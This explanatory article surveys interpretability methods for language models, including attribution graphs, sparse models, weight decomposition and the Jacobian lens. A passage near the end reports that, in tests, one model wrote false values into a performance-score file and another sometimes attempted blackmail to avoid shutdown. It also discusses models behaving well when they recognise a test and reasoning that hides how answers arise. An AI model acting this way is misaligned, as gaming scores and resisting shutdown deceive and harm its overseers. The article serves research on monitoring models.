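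Other groups tested whether dictionaries are useful despite their flaws. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried them on more than 100 classification tasks, including some with little data or unreliable labels. Dictionary items sometimes did better than standard classifiers, but adding them to a set of those classifiers gave no consistent advantage. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept and found that asking for it in the prompt worked better than amplifying a dictionary item. A team at Google DeepMind found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoders did, and cut back its work on the method.

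Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tests begin with a concept the researchers can already name. A probe trained on labelled examples of harmful requests should be good at finding harmful requests. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find a concept that nobody thought to look for, such as one linked to an odd behaviour the model learned in training.

### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect dictionary would not show how one item leads to another. In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing those connections on a single prompt. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph, and making one takes four steps:

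1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, which imitates a single feed-forward layer, it has dictionary items that can each contribute to the outputs of all the later feed-forward layers as well.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention heads look and how far the transcoder's imitation is off, and hold both fixed.
3. The effect of one active item on another is now a simple product of its activation and a fixed weight, so they can draw an arrow for each effect.
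4. They discard the weak arrows, group similar items by hand, and test the resulting story by changing those items in the original model.

For Network A, the exclusive-or network, a graph for the input (1,1) would have two arrows to the output, one from h1 labeled 2 and one from h2 labeled −2.

In one case Anthropic studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it, although a model that produces one token at a time could in principle wait until the end of the line to look for one. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

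In another case, the prompt was the sum 36 + 59. The graph had two main parallel paths. One estimated the answer at roughly 88 to 97. The other dealt only with the last digits, and had an item for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph showed no such step. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had separately learned to do it by being trained to predict the answers.

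The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published came from that quarter. Even a successful graph leaves out a lot. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. The part of the calculation that the transcoder fails to reproduce appears only as unexplained error.

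A graph also describes only one prompt. A graph of Network A for the input (1,0) would leave out h2, the neuron that makes the network compute exclusive-or.

### A check against a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (June 2025) tested circuit tracing on a task that other researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

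The Goodfire researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 items, made a graph for the sentence above and picked out the most influential items. They then varied the starting year across the whole century to see what each item did. Several items raised the scores of later years, which is broadly what the task requires. But one of the most influential strongly favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 after a war that began in 90. Another affected the scores only when the starting year was 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137 in influence, did the opposite of what was needed and favoured low numbers. Items for even numbers and for multiples of five had no clear counterparts in the earlier account.

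GPT-2 may use some of these extra pieces, in which case the 2023 account was too simple. Or the transcoder may have split one general comparison into many special cases. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, partly because the researchers chose the items using a single sentence. They suggest that combining many sentences might give a cleaner circuit. They also measured each item's effect in isolation, which can mislead if items work together. The check does show that a graph can contain relevant, readable items and still differ from an account built on neurons.

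### Models and weights that are easier to read

Another approach is to train a model that is simpler to begin with. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published work on weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces nearly all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher has far fewer paths to follow.

One task was to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it good at the task, and found a procedure in two steps:

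1. One neuron detects any quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

The model could still do the task when researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, but it failed when they removed the circuit's few connections. A programmer could write the same procedure in a couple of lines, which is not true of most explanations of language models. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted equally well.

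These models are small and take a lot of computing power to train for what they can do, and the researchers didn't know how to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A readable new model also doesn't explain the models people already use.

Weight decomposition splits an existing network's weights, instead of its activations, into simpler parts. The parts have to add up to the original weights, and the method looks for a split in which each input needs as few parts as possible. To test a split, researchers remove random combinations of the parts that an input supposedly doesn't need and check whether the output stays the same. In early work, the method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. Goodfire published a more scalable version in June 2025, and the same lead researcher's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* followed in May 2026.

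The parts add up to the original weights, so this method leaves no remainder, unlike autoencoders. That doesn't make a split meaningful, because the same weights can be split in many ways, just as 12 is both 7 plus 5 and 10 plus 2. The evidence that the parts are real has to come from the removal tests.

### Words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, describes a way to read some of a model's intermediate results as words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream would alter the score of every token in the vocabulary, both at that position and later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives one direction per token, which tends to make the model produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. The tokens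 whose directions are most strongly present at a given point form a short list of words. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, the table of slopes it uses.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden middle step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

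Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work in the same layers. The lens also showed the steps of a longer calculation in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49.

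In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of several people Anthropic invited to respond, reports that he replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and found them convincing. He also considered another explanation for how a model completes prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities and arrive at Paris without identifying France as a separate step. He thinks the layer results make this unlikely, although in some of his tests on Qwen, swapping the country and swapping the city worked about equally well.

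A model can use the same word to answer several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" inside the model changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to match. In 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

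Much of what a model does never appears in the lists the lens produces. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of a fixed width. When they asked for the width, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lists. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the width, the same swap changed the answer from F to S. But when the model only had to continue the passage, no numbers appeared, and it kept breaking lines in the right place with or without the swap, so it must have been tracking the width in some other form.

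The researchers also removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position over a range of layers. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Yet these directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and typically only about 25 are active at once. The paper's title comes from a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The experiments on spiders and line breaks don't depend on that comparison.

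The lens has clear gaps. It gives single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present without showing how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise, and lists from later layers sometimes make no sense either. Nanda points out that it finds the values a model computes but reveals little about how the model computes them. For example, it can show that the model goes from webs to spiders to 8, but not how it gets from webs to spiders or what it would do with an animal nobody has asked it about.

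### Describing activations in sentences

A single word often isn't enough to describe what an activation represents, so researchers have also trained models to write longer descriptions. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes an activation in ordinary text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true as a person would read it, because the two models could come to use certain phrases with a different meaning.

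In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues used a related approach, training a model to answer questions about another model's activations. They tested it on models that had been given particular knowledge or bad tendencies through extra training. Its answers could reveal what had been added even when it wasn't mentioned in the prompt. This is a fair test because the researchers knew what they had added.

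Descriptions are harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor several of these tools and compared the results. According to Nanda, the Jacobian lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and, in some settings, about as well as natural language autoencoders. But he wasn't sure that the answers the study counted as correct were right, because those answers relied on natural language autoencoders.

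### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not explain how the model reached its answer, because a model can give a fluent account of a method it didn't use, as the example of 36 + 59 shows. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare this to the way people invent explanations for their own behaviour.

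The model gave that account after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can be incomplete too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives two more serious examples. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, and edited the file containing the score. While it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Before it had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". It never attempted blackmail until the researchers removed the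 directions for words like these, and then it sometimes did.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the good behaviour depended partly on the model recognising a test. Nanda is more cautious, because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and writing "this seems fake" changes what the model writes next.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence because models often depend on it. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer immediately than if it could write out the steps. The written steps apparently held results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations. A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so on hard problems it has to write down some intermediate results. Nanda expects this need to become a weaker safeguard as larger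 models do more steps before writing each token.

### Four things people call the share explained

People often ask how much of a language model researchers can explain, and several very different percentages could be the answer.

| What researchers measure | A recent figure |
|---|---|
| Neurons whose meaning someone can describe | About 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, by Cammarata's preliminary estimate |
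| Variance in the activations that a dictionary reconstructs | 85% for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues |
| Performance that remains when the explanation replaces the original | 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 Small, in Goodfire's test |
| Prompts on which researchers could trace how the answer came about | About a quarter, in Anthropic's 2025 work |

These figures come from different models, but they would differ even for a single model. Suppose an answer depends on 20 neurons and researchers understand a random 90% of all neurons. The chance that they understand all 20 is 12%.

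The share of variance a dictionary reconstructs can be just as misleading. If one activation has a variance of 99 but no effect on the output, and another has a variance of 1 but determines the output, a dictionary that reconstructs only the first captures 99% of the variance but nothing that affects the output. The words in the Jacobian lens are a real example. They account for less than a tenth of the variance, but the model fails most hidden-step questions without them.

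Performance seems the safest measure of an explanation, though the result depends on the scale used. In Anthropic's work, token accuracy means how often the model's top prediction stays the same after transcoders replace its feed-forward layers. By that measure, the Goodfire replacement differed from GPT-2 on about four tokens in ten. Other researchers compare the rise in loss with the rise from setting the same activations to zero. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 2.2 with the explanation in place and to 12 with zeros, the explanation has recovered 98% of the loss. But even a small rise in loss can cancel the benefit of a great deal of training, as it did for GPT-4.

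Tracing prompts comes closest to what most people mean by an explanation. It also depends most on human judgement, because the researchers decide which prompts to try and when they are satisfied.

### Whether to aim for a full explanation

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards a complete account of how a model computes its outputs. In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from that aim. They now start from a practical problem, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and use whichever method solves it, including simple ones like reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. They changed course partly because progress had been slow, and partly because an elegant account of a model's insides is easy to believe and hard to check, whereas researchers can quickly tell whether a method has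 helped with a practical task. For example, the dictionaries from their autoencoders had looked impressive until the team compared them with ordinary probes.

Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defended the more ambitious aim in the same month. The main argument for it is that understanding why a system fails lets people fix the cause instead of dealing with failures one at a time. KataGo's developers, who lacked that understanding, trained their program against each new attack, but other attacks kept working. Full understanding might also reveal a fault that has not yet caused any visible failure and that no practical test would have been designed to find. Goodfire hopes to build models with the precision of written software, which would also require something close to full understanding.

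So far the practical side has produced more results on large models, while the ambitious side has had its best results on small or specially trained ones. That could change if weight decomposition or sparse training works at a larger scale. The quotation-mark circuit shows that one behaviour of a language model can be explained completely.

The Jacobian lens is already useful for the narrower aim. Nanda expects it to produce many false positives and to miss things, but he wants to use it on Google's Gemini models because an investigator who sees "injection" in a list of words has a new idea to test. For someone who wants to rule out a hidden plan, the words the lens misses matter more than the ones it shows. Gurnee and colleagues say the lens isn't sufficient for that, because a harmful habit that training has reinforced often enough might operate without appearing in it, as the line breaks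 do.
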